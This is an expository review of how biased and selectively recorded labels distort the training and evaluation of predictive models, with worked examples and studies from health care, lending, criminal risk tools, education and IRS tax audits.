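A standard correction for selective labels gives more weight to people whose outcomes are rarely recorded. Suppose 200 patients in group B have a fever. Doctors test 160 of them and find 96 sick. Of the 800 without a fever, they test 40 and find 4 sick. If the doctors chose whom to test at random within each set, every tested patient with a fever represents 1.25 patients and every tested patient without one represents 20. The estimated number of sick people is 96 × 1.25 + 4 × 20 = 200, which is correct.

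The correction works only if someone recorded which patients had fevers. Otherwise, each of the 200 tested patients represents five people, and the estimate is 500. The corrected estimate can also be imprecise because it may depend heavily on a few people. In this example, four sick people account for 80 of the estimated 200.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend weighting to a model that is about to move to a new population, such as another hospital's patients. Their method also gives more weight to the kinds of patients who are common in the new hospital. It combines the weights with a second model that predicts how large the first model's errors will be for each kind of patient. It needs four assumptions:

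- Among patients with the same recorded features, whether the outcome was recorded is unrelated to what it was.
- The same features imply the same risk in both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of having the outcome recorded.
- The old hospital treated enough patients of the kinds that the new one treats.

The available data cannot directly test the first two. The researchers tried the method on US intensive-care records, using real patient features but simulated outcomes so they knew the right answer. At the three hospitals whose patients differed from the original patients, the method was less biased than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. With real laboratory results, its estimate of the model's error at some hospitals was well above the uncorrected estimate, though nobody could check which was right. In further simulations, the researchers made whether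 an outcome was recorded depend on an unrecorded factor that also affected the outcome. Every method they tested became more biased as that factor's influence grew.

Valdrighi and colleagues use a model to fill in the outcomes of refused applicants, again assuming that past decisions depended only on recorded features. Errors in the filled-in outcomes affect a group more if the lender refused a larger share of its members. For example, if the model overestimates repayment among refused applicants by 10 percentage points, the estimated repayment rate is 8 points too high in a group with 80% refusals and 4 points too high in a group with 40%. The two groups would appear to differ by 4 points even if their true rates were equal.

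Some methods allow for unrecorded information but need a different assumption. One uses a *shadow variable*, a recorded characteristic that helps predict repayment but did not itself influence the decision to lend. Bücker shows why such a variable is hard to find in a lender's own records. A lender that builds its scorecard to predict default as well as possible will use every characteristic that improves the prediction. A usable shadow variable would have to predict repayment in a way the scorecard could not represent, such as through an interaction between characteristics.

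Bücker co-wrote an earlier analysis of the German bank that used the number of months applicants had lived at their current address. This had almost no influence on acceptance, but it did not predict repayment either. The analysis estimated that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for good risks than for bad ones with the same recorded characteristics. Bücker's reanalysis found that the data were compatible with any figure from 1.6 to about 630,000, and did not claim that even this range was reliable.

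A more cautious approach is to calculate a range instead of a single estimate. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, sets a limit on how far the odds of an outcome can differ between people with and without recorded outcomes who otherwise look the same. If half of the recorded borrowers of some type defaulted and the odds can differ by a factor of two, then between a third and two thirds of the unrecorded people of that type would default. The limit has to come from outside knowledge. (Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use ranges of this general kind when testing for less discriminatory alternatives.)

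To test the approach, Mansouri hid more than half of a set of known loan outcomes and compared three models by their average error on the 5% of borrowers they predicted worst. With the correct limit, the ranges identified the better model in 37 of 60 comparisons, all correctly. Mansouri then assumed instead that hidden and recorded outcomes followed the same pattern, and compared the models on the worst 10% as well as the worst 5%. This produced a winner in all 120 comparisons, but the wrong one in 16.

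Including refused applicants can also change which model looks best. Using 2012 data from LendingClub, a US online lender, Mansouri found that the model with the lowest worst-case error among accepted borrowers had the highest worst-case error among all applicants. That result is uncertain because LendingClub had lent to none of the 180,903 applicants, out of 390,644, with credit scores below 660, so their estimated outcomes are extrapolated from people with higher scores.

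### What the records cannot settle

When earlier decision-makers used information that is not in the data, the records of their decisions fit very different facts. In the patient example, without any assumption about the untested, between 18% and 58% of group A could be sick, and between 10% and 90% of group B. It may be reasonable to assume that doctors tested the likeliest cases first, so that untested patients are no sicker on average than tested ones. That narrows the ranges to 18–30% for A and 10–50% for B, but either group could still be the sicker one. The low ends are the earlier figures from counting the untested as healthy, and the high ends are those from leaving them out.

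More records of the same kind would not remove the uncertainty caused by missing outcomes. In one of Mansouri's simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 people cut the width of the reported range from 0.61 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. But about 0.09 of the width came from the missing outcomes at every sample size.

New outcomes reduce the uncertainty, and some reduce it more than others. When Mansouri revealed about 16% of the hidden loan outcomes, choosing those that could most affect the assessment, the uncertainty fell by a median of 61%. Revealing the same number at random reduced it by 16%. A hospital could do something similar by testing selected patients or obtaining their records from other hospitals.

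A lender cannot know whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan. Similarly, a treatment decision can prevent doctors from seeing whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements of what would have happened to such patients. It warns that statistical corrections are hard to justify when the decision may have depended on things that doctors noticed at the bedside but nobody measured. However, experts' judgements may also be biased.

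Comparing decision-makers can also help. If a lender assigns applications to loan officers at random, the lenient officers' loans show whether people whom stricter officers would have refused repay. But this provides no information about applicants whom every officer would refuse. To learn about them, the lender would have to approve some of them at random and wait to see who repays.

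## Experiments that score the same model on biased and on fairer answers

A bank or hospital usually has only one set of recorded answers, so it cannot measure how much wrong answers distort a model's score. Researchers can measure this if they have two sets of answers for the same people, one biased and one fairer. They train a model on the biased answers, as a company would, and then score its predictions against each set, using people who were not in the training data. The difference between the two scores shows how misleading an ordinary test would have been.

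Data with two sets of answers are rare, so researchers mostly create them by taking records they are willing to treat as correct and corrupting a copy.

### Corrupting fair records on purpose

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) ran one of the broadest experiments of this kind in *No evaluation without fair representation*. They chose education records in which male and female students passed at similar rates, and assumed that every student had received the result they deserved. The models predicted who would pass.

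| Data set | Students | Male | Pass rate | Male pass rate minus female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student (a school course in Portuguese) | 649 | 41% | 85% | −5.7 points |
| StudentBalanced (the same, with some passing girls removed) | 532 | 50% | 81% | 0 |
| OULADstem (an online science course) | 7,040 | 82% | 48% | −2.5 points |
| OULADsocial (an online social science course) | 7,632 | 12% | 49% | −2.6 points |

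The researchers treated male students as the disadvantaged group. To inject label bias, they lowered every male student's mark, added random noise to all the marks and recalculated who had passed. The largest penalty was half the range of marks, or 10 points if marks run from 0 to 20. If the pass mark is 10, a penalty of just 2 points turns a boy's 11 into a failing 9, while a boy with 18 still passes.

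To inject selection bias, they left the results alone and removed students in one of three ways:

- *Random selection* removes male students at random.
- *Self-selection* removes male students, mostly those with low marks. It imitates a job in a male-dominated field for which only the best-qualified women apply.
- *Malicious selection* removes male students who passed and female students who failed, as someone might do to make one group look worse.

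The researchers trained a neural network, a decision tree and a random forest (which combines many decision trees) at each of ten levels of bias, with and without eight corrections for unfairness. They then scored each model on the corrupted and original versions of its test set. The results below are mainly for the random forest, which was the most accurate and stable of the three.

### How each fault distorted the scores

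Legast and colleagues used five measures. Three depend on the labels: accuracy, the equalized odds gap (the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates) and an index of how unequally the model's benefits and errors fall on individuals. The other two depend only on the decisions and the inputs: the difference in selection rates, and how consistently the model treats similar students.

Label bias distorted all three label-based measures and left the other two unchanged. The inequality index always showed less unfairness on the biased answers than on the fair ones.

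Selection bias distorted all five measures, though its largest distortion was smaller than the largest from label bias. So the selection rate and the impact ratio, which wrong labels cannot affect, can still be distorted when people are missing from the test set. Suppose 100 boys and 100 girls take a test, and half of each group deserve to pass. An unfair model passes all 50 deserving girls but only 30 of the deserving boys, so the impact ratio is 0.6. If 40 of the boys who deserved to fail are missing from the test set, the model passes 30 of the remaining 60 boys. Its selection rate is then 50% for both groups, and the impact ratio is 1.

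Self-selection had this effect in the experiment, making models look fairer to male students than they were. Malicious selection made them look less fair.

The faults also differed in how much they harmed the models themselves. Label bias badly damaged both accuracy and fairness. In OULADsocial, though, it barely changed overall accuracy because men were only 12% of the students, so the harm was visible only in measures that separated the groups.

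Random selection had almost no effect beyond shrinking the data set. The other two kinds of selection bias did little harm in the large data sets, except when malicious selection was extreme. They did more harm when the researchers removed the most informative inputs, because the models then relied more on a student's sex. With good inputs and plenty of data, selection bias was often a bigger problem in testing than in training, so a sound model could score badly because the test set was skewed.

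### Choosing the wrong correction

Engineers also use test scores to choose between corrections, and biased answers can lead them to choose the wrong one. When Legast and colleagues injected label bias into OULADstem, two versions of reject option classification came closest to the fair answers. This method revises the decisions the model is least confident about, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other. When scored against the biased answers, both versions seemed to do badly on accuracy and fairness.

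Three other corrections looked good on the biased answers but lost a lot of accuracy on the fair ones. The first, *massaging*, changes borderline labels in the training data until both groups have the same pass rate. The second removes sex from the inputs, and the third adjusts the finished model's decisions to equalise error rates.

The next table gives the researchers' overall verdicts on all eight corrections, judged on the fair answers and excluding the most extreme levels of bias.

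| Correction | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the training records | Helps | Nearly restores the fair model | Nearly restores the fair model |
| Massaging | Helps | Adds unfairness | Adds unfairness |
| Removing sex from the inputs | Helps | Nearly restores the fair model | Nearly restores the fair model |
| Changing decisions to equalise error rates | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
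| Giving some people their group's average score | Doesn't help | Adds unfairness | Adds unfairness |
| Reject option, for equal selection rates | Nearly restores the fair model | Adds unfairness | Adds unfairness |
| Reject option, for equal true positive rates | Varies | Varies | Adds unfairness |
| Reject option, for equal average error rates | Varies | Varies | Doesn't help |

Massaging, a correction that changes labels, can repair one fault and aggravate another. When the labels are right but people are missing from the data, it introduces errors. Under self-selection, the remaining male students are unusually strong, so their pass rate is already higher than the female students'. Massaging can only turn male fails into passes and female passes into fails, which widens the gap.

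An engineer has to know what is wrong with the records to choose well. Legast and colleagues found some patterns linking the biased scores to the fair ones, but not enough to infer a model's real behavior from its biased scores. Removing sex from the inputs worked on these records but may not work as well on other data. Sex had little to do with passing here, and the researchers expect the method to work less well where other inputs reveal a person's group.

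Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested fairness methods on four standard data sets, including COMPAS, and an artificial one. They corrupted only the training data, by flipping the disadvantaged group's favourable labels at random or removing some of its members, and scored the models on the original test data. As the bias grew, many of the methods became much less accurate and less fair. A model with no fairness correction, trained on the uncorrupted data, was often both more accurate and fairer.

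A few methods still performed well, including reweighting, Jiang and Nachum's version of it, and *exponentiated gradient*, which retrains a model repeatedly with different penalties for its errors until the model meets a fairness rule.

### Biased answers from real people

Injected bias is simpler than real prejudice, which may depend on a combination of someone's group and their other characteristics. Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders therefore collected biased answers from people. Their data set, introduced in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), describes 856 school students, half of them boys, from the same public collection that Legast and colleagues used.

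The students' exam results serve as the fair labels. Lenders and Calders (2022) argue in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* that every student, unlike a rejected job applicant, had the chance to show what they could do in the exam.

For the biased labels, participants read short profiles of eight students at a time, with details such as how much each one studied and drank. They ranked the students by expected performance and guessed their grades. The researchers expected prejudice against boys, who are stereotyped as lazy and immature. They also encouraged this prejudice in some participants by first showing them examples or statistics in which boys did worse.

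Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, gives the results of turning the rankings into pass and fail labels:

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 361 of 428 | 346 of 428 |
| Passed, but labelled as failing | 54 of 361 (15%) | 105 of 346 (30%) |
| Failed, but labelled as passing | 17 of 67 (25%) | 7 of 82 (9%) |

Of the 159 students wrongly labelled as failing, 94 had a recorded study time of less than two hours. Among students who drank the most, participants wrongly labelled 37% of the girls and 34% of the boys as failing, but far more boys were in that category. Some of the bias against boys therefore came from stereotypes about bad students in general, which more boys than girls fit.

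Lenders trained models on the participants' labels with four corrections. Massaging and exponentiated gradient did well when scored on those same labels. They also brought the predicted pass rates of boys and girls closer together when scored on the exam results, but were worse than an uncorrected model at predicting who had passed. Lenders calls this "window dressing", because the boys who gained a pass were not necessarily the ones who had earned it. A method that looks for people whose labels are worse than those of similar people in the other group was more promising, especially when combined with a simple model.

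Exponentiated gradient was one of the stable methods in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues. The results may differ because Sharma's team flipped labels at random, while the participants' mistakes in the other study followed stereotypes that a model could learn. The two studies also applied different fairness rules, which makes their results harder to compare.

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) ran ten fairness methods on the same students, varying how strongly each method enforced fairness. Fairer models were less accurate when scored on the participants' labels, which is the usual pattern, but more accurate when scored on the exam results. The methods that had looked better on the participants' labels did worse on the exam results.

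Both studies found that performance on the biased labels poorly predicted performance on the exam results. They differ on whether enforcing fairness improves true accuracy, since two of Lenders's corrections lowered it. The studies used different models and mostly different methods, and with only 856 students, the test sets were small enough for chance to affect the results. Defrance and colleagues also used five census data sets of about 620,000 to 3.2 million records each, but could not repeat the comparison on them because they have only one set of labels.

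### Why the trade-off can disappear

When labels are biased, the model that fits them best may not be the best on the true labels, so a fairness rule that excludes it may improve true accuracy. The argument that fairness reduces accuracy is that a fairness rule leaves engineers fewer models to choose from, and the best of those left cannot be better than the best of them all. This is correct as long as the models are chosen and judged on the same labels.

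In the earlier evening-college example, a model copied assessors who had wrongly rejected 200 qualified people from group B. Suppose the engineers now make it accept more people from B:

| Additional people accepted from B | Impact ratio | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 100% | 90% |
| 100 evening-college graduates | 0.8 | 95% | 95% |
| All 200 evening-college graduates | 1.0 | 90% | 100% |
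| 200 unqualified people instead | 1.0 | 90% | 80% |

In the first three rows, every step towards equal selection rates lowers measured accuracy and raises true accuracy by the same amount. The model in the last row only looks as fair as the one above it. It has the same impact ratio and measured accuracy, but it is right about far fewer people.

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) generated artificial data in which the true labels were unrelated to a person's group, then biased a copy of the labels. They also used the COMPAS records, treating recorded reoffending as the true label and dropping some records so that both groups had the same reoffending rate. Fairer models sometimes scored worse than an ordinary one on the biased labels, but they scored better on the unbiased labels, and their lead grew as the researchers added more label bias.

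Wick and colleagues anticipate the objection that treating the groups equally was bound to improve accuracy because the experiment assumed they were equal to begin with. They point out that a model which decides at random also treats the groups equally but is useless. Still, the improvement depends heavily on that assumption. When they used the COMPAS records without first equalising the groups, enforcing equal selection rates initially lowered accuracy even on the unbiased labels, and raised it only once they had injected enough label bias.

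Whether there is a trade-off thus depends on how the real difference between the groups compares with the error in the labels. Suppose 50% of one group and 45% of another are qualified, but biased labels put the second group at 25%. A model that follows the labels accepts 20 percentage points too few people from the second group, while one that accepts 50% of each group accepts only 5 points too many. If the labels had put the second group at 43%, following them would have been more accurate, with only 2 points too few accepted.

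Legast and colleagues also found no trade-off when they scored models on fair answers. Several corrections improved both accuracy and fairness, including fairness between similar individuals. The researchers left the original Student data out of that comparison because its 5.7-point gap in pass rates conflicted with their assumption that the groups were equal. Their result therefore covers only groups that are equal or nearly so.

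Selection bias can also stop a fairness rule from achieving its aim. In another experiment, Wick and colleagues made people with favourable labels less likely to belong to the disadvantaged group in the training data, but not in the test data. Two methods that equalised selection rates in the training data overcompensated, which made them unfair to the other group and less accurate. A third method equalised selection rates on a separate, unlabelled sample. Its selection rates stayed almost equal because that sample did not have this bias. An employer might use its current applicants as such a sample.

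### Wrong labels compared with missing people

People often recommend collecting more data on disadvantaged groups to make models fairer. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* used seven data sets to compare the harm from having too few people from such groups with the harm from wrong labels. The researchers corrupted the training data and left the test data unchanged. The table shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, for five of their eight comparisons.

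| Prediction and disadvantaged group | No added bias | Group removed from training | A fifth of its positive labels flipped | All its positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Good credit risk, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| No reoffending (COMPAS), Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
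| Employment, people who are not white | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, the ones for income and X-rays. Flipping labels usually did more damage, but it made little difference in the COMPAS and employment data.

The explanation seems to be how easily a model can infer a person's group. The researchers tested this by predicting group membership from the other inputs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was above 0.9 for the income and X-ray data, but below 0.7 for COMPAS and employment. When a model cannot distinguish the groups, its mistakes affect both. In the employment data, wrong labels for one group lowered the true positive rate of both groups, so the gap between them stayed small. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the labels are sound.

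With a fifth of the labels flipped, training without the disadvantaged group produced a smaller gap than training with it in six of the eight comparisons, although most of these differences were small relative to the variation between runs. The paper urges practitioners not to use this result as an excuse to neglect inclusion. It recommends using scarce, reliable data about disadvantaged groups for testing, where they can reveal a problem that biased records would hide.

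That advice works only if what the model learns from everyone else also applies to the group left out of training. A model trained only on men, for example, could not learn how women's heart attack symptoms differ.

### A shrinking gap that was really growing

Auditors often compare successive versions of a model to see whether it is becoming fairer. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* shows that auditors who score the versions against biased answers can mistake a fairer version for a less fair one, or the reverse. Segmentation means marking which parts of an image belong to an object. The researchers took outlines for 30,000 photographs of faces and shrank some of those for women but none of those for men. They scored each model by how much its outlines overlapped with this altered set, and then with the original outlines.

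With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the model scored 11.4 percentage points higher for men than for women on the recorded outlines. With three quarters shrunk, this measured gap fell to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

The model had probably started to imitate the mistakes. At first, it drew fairly full outlines for women, and the test counted many of them as errors because the recorded outlines were too small. Once it drew smaller outlines, they matched the faulty records more often and the women's actual faces less often.

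The measured gap was therefore too large at first and too small later. When the researchers enlarged half of the women's outlines instead of shrinking them, the measured gap was again too large, at 8.3 points compared with a true gap of 1.7. An auditor with only the recorded outlines would not know whether to adjust the figure up or down. The paper warns that trying to close the measured gap could widen the true one.

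The researchers also developed a correction that learns a separate drawing style for each group and then uses the men's style for everyone. When all of the women's outlines were too small, it reduced the true gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points. But it requires knowing which group's outlines to trust.

### What the fairer answers rest on

In most of these experiments the researchers chose the type and amount of bias, so the results show how a given fault would affect a model and its score, but not how common such faults are in bank or employer records. Even the participants who judged the students were not teachers making real decisions, and some had just seen material meant to prejudice them. Unlike Amsterdam's welfare model, these models were never used on live cases.

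The experiments are also not fully independent of one another. Legast and colleagues, Lenders, and Defrance and colleagues all used the same collection of school records, and Calders worked on two of the three projects.

These experiments also assume that their "fair" answers are fair. Three of the studies used COMPAS records as the uncorrupted standard, although those records count rearrests and so miss reoffenders whom the police never catch. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* says its test sets are unbiased only in the sense that the researchers added no bias to them. Exam results are a good record of who passed, but Lenders notes that some students may have had more family support or been able to afford a tutor.

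Legast and colleagues argue that imperfect baseline data do not invalidate their comparison, because it still measures the difference between a given "fair world" and a distorted copy. This is a good defence of the finding that scores depend heavily on the answers used, which holds whichever set of answers is closer to the truth. But the claim that a correction made a model better holds only if the answers the researchers called fair really were fairer.

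## Systems in use, checked against an independent measure

Researchers can test a model that a hospital, lender or tax authority already uses by comparing its scores with a second record of the same people, one that the model was not trained on. They check whether people from different groups who have the same score are also alike on the second record. For example, they can compare a score trained on medical bills with blood tests. If the tests show that one group is sicker than another at the same score, the model underestimates the sicker group's needs, however well it predicts bills.

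### Equal costs, unequal illness

In the best-known check of this kind, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

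The researchers had scores from between 2013 and 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered the others above the 55th percentile. The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year as a proxy for medical need.

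The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost. Among patients with the median score, later care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, it cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The researchers then compared the scores with diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

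Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so Black patients could be sicker than white patients with equal costs. Black patients had lower bills for surgery and specialists but higher bills for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices, but they do not estimate how much each contributes.

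Comparing selection rates would not have exposed the problem either, because Black patients qualified automatically at a higher rate than white patients. They made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, which means that roughly 4.5% of Black patients qualified, compared with 2.8% of white patients. Only the comparison with illness shows that Black patients' share was still too small.

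### Changing the label

The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate the size of the shortfall. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not select patients this way, because the simulation used information about how ill the patients turned out to be.

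A separate experiment tested the effect of changing the label. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, then evaluated them on a held-out third of the data. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
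| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. An engineer comparing accuracy would have had little reason to worry about that choice, because each model predicted the other models' outcomes reasonably well.

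Doctors made the final decision for many patients but corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the algorithm's prediction target from cost to an index combining health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same inputs and training process and added no fairness rule.

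On 25 October 2019, within days of the paper's publication, New York regulators wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. The regulators identified the algorithm as Impact Pro and told the company to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

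Researchers have since looked for ways to detect such a label before anyone uses the model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies AEquity, a measure based on how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, AEquity differed sharply between Black and white patients when the label was cost, and the difference disappeared when the label was chronic conditions. The measure could help a hospital choose between two labels, but only if the hospital has already thought of the better one and collected the data for it.

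Developers sometimes choose a poor label because a model can predict it well. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a Latin American country's system for finding children whose rights are at risk. The auditors tested five possible labels and found that the developers had chosen theirs, entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families, because the model predicted it best, not because it was the closest to a violation of rights. Indigenous children received higher scores than other children even though the developers had left indigenous status out of the model.

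### Arrest in place of offending

Courts and prisons in many countries use tools that predict whether someone will be rearrested. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that evaluators often call these tools objective because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same score. That reasoning works only if the same arrest record reflects the same behaviour for everyone. If police catch one person for every second offence and another for every fifth, two arrests imply about four offences by the first person and ten by the second.

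Police practice affects who has a record. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study of Seattle that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Because police concentrated on certain areas, they were more likely to arrest a Black person who delivered drugs than a white person who did. Such gaps vary greatly with the type of crime and the location, which makes them hard to correct for.

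Most tests of risk tools for racial bias nevertheless treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending, and few researchers have tried to measure how much bias this introduces, according to Neil and Zanger-Tishler's review *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2024). Calculations by Fogliato and colleagues show only how much it could matter that some people reoffend without being arrested, because nobody has a list of who actually reoffended.

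*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, recommends placing more trust in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as whether a defendant failed to appear in court. This is sensible for a tool that predicts missed court dates, but it doesn't help much with one that predicts crime, because someone who attends every hearing may still reoffend.

### When more information makes a model worse

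Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when a model's label is a proxy, such as arrest for offending, adding an input can improve predictions of arrest and worsen predictions of offending. Engineers usually give a model every input that might help, on the assumption that useless ones won't affect the predictions.

Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in Northside and a fifth of those in Southside, and people in both places commit six offences a year on average. One person from each place was arrested twice last year, which implies four offences by the Northsider and ten by the Southsider. Suppose also that a person's number of offences tends to move halfway back towards the average the following year.

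| | Northsider | Southsider |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 10 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 8 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A model that uses only their past arrests gives both people the same score. A model that also uses where they live rates the Northsider as the higher risk, which is correct for arrests but not for offending.

In general, engineers should leave an input out if, among people who are alike on the model's other inputs, it goes up with the recorded outcome and down with the true one, or the reverse. In symbols, let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the other inputs and Z the input in question. E means an average over everyone, and Cov(Y, Z | X) measures how Y and Z vary together among people with the same X. Leaving Z out improves predictions of Y if

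sign(E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]) = −sign(E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]).

It also improves them if the average on the left is zero. The proof compares the best possible predictions of Y′ with and without Z, and assumes that Z enters the prediction as a straight-line term. It relies on a more general formula. If Ŷ is the prediction that uses Z, and errors are mean squared errors, then

added error on Y = (reduction in error on Y′) − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)].

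The first term on the right is never negative, so an input that greatly improves predictions of arrest must also be strongly related to offending to be worth including. In the straight-line case, the formula implies that Z helps only if its average covariance with offending is more than half its average covariance with arrest. Living in a heavily policed area could therefore be a harmful input even if people there offend slightly more. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include more information generally holds.

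Engineers can use their records to calculate how Z relates to arrest, but not how it relates to offending. To explore what difference this makes, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict rearrest from age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They had data on actual rearrests but had to simulate offending. In the simulation, they varied one number, ρ (rho), which sets how living with heavy policing relates to future offending among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests.

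The simpler model was better at distinguishing future offenders from others when ρ was negative, and the model with location was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The choice between them therefore depends on the assumed value of ρ, but the experiment cannot show which value is correct for that county.

Their second test used the health data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which are synthetic imitations of the original records. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. They then checked the selections against a health outcome, counting how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients. This suggests that a hospital with only cost labels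 could partly remedy the problem by not giving the model past costs.

### Tax audits and the choice of target

Tax authorities have the selective labels problem because they usually learn about errors only on the returns they audit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also audits some randomly chosen returns almost line by line, which provides an independent check on how it selects its other audits.

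In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) investigated why the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Their data included about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014, along with nearly 72,000 random audits.

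Much of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. The IRS automatically selects most of the claimants it audits. Its main selection programme looks for people who claim too much in refundable credits, which the government pays even to those who owe no tax. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of claimants to audit.

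| How the IRS selects claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual method | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target from overclaimed credits to total underpayment reverses the gap. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim for, and these mistakes lead to large overclaims. The people who underpaid most were disproportionately non-Black. Many of them had hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit.

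The choice of target explains only part of the gap. A perfect search for overclaimed credits would have produced a smaller gap than the actual method did, and the researchers found signs that prediction errors contributed. For example, the birth records the IRS uses to check claims more often lacked the father's details when the taxpayer was Black.

The IRS may want to police overclaimed credits for their own sake, and unlike medical cost, they are not a distorted record of something else. They are also cheap to check. An audit costs $23, or about $370 if the claimant has substantial business income. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that shifting audits toward claimants with business income would find extra tax far exceeding the extra cost, but that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants in the short term. Their simulations show that the racial gap results largely from a policy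 choice, which a test of how accurately the model predicts overclaims would not assess.

### Errors in the other direction

A model's errors do not always harm the group people expect. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues studied 79,251 personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019. If the platform judged risk correctly and priced loans accordingly, loans to each group should have been about equally profitable. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

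The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers built a model from the same inputs. The model underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's, which suggests that Black borrowers paid too little for their risk and women too much. Adding race and gender to the model would correct the errors, but the researchers say it would break US lending law. Their main analysis covers only people who received loans, so it cannot show whether the platform wrongly refused Black applicants.

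A system that predicts a questionable label can still be useful. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in a US child protection agency. Social workers deciding which reported families to investigate could see a score that predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care. Foster placement depends partly on the agency's own decisions, so the researchers used hospital records as an independent measure of harm. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injury by 21% without increasing the number of investigations.

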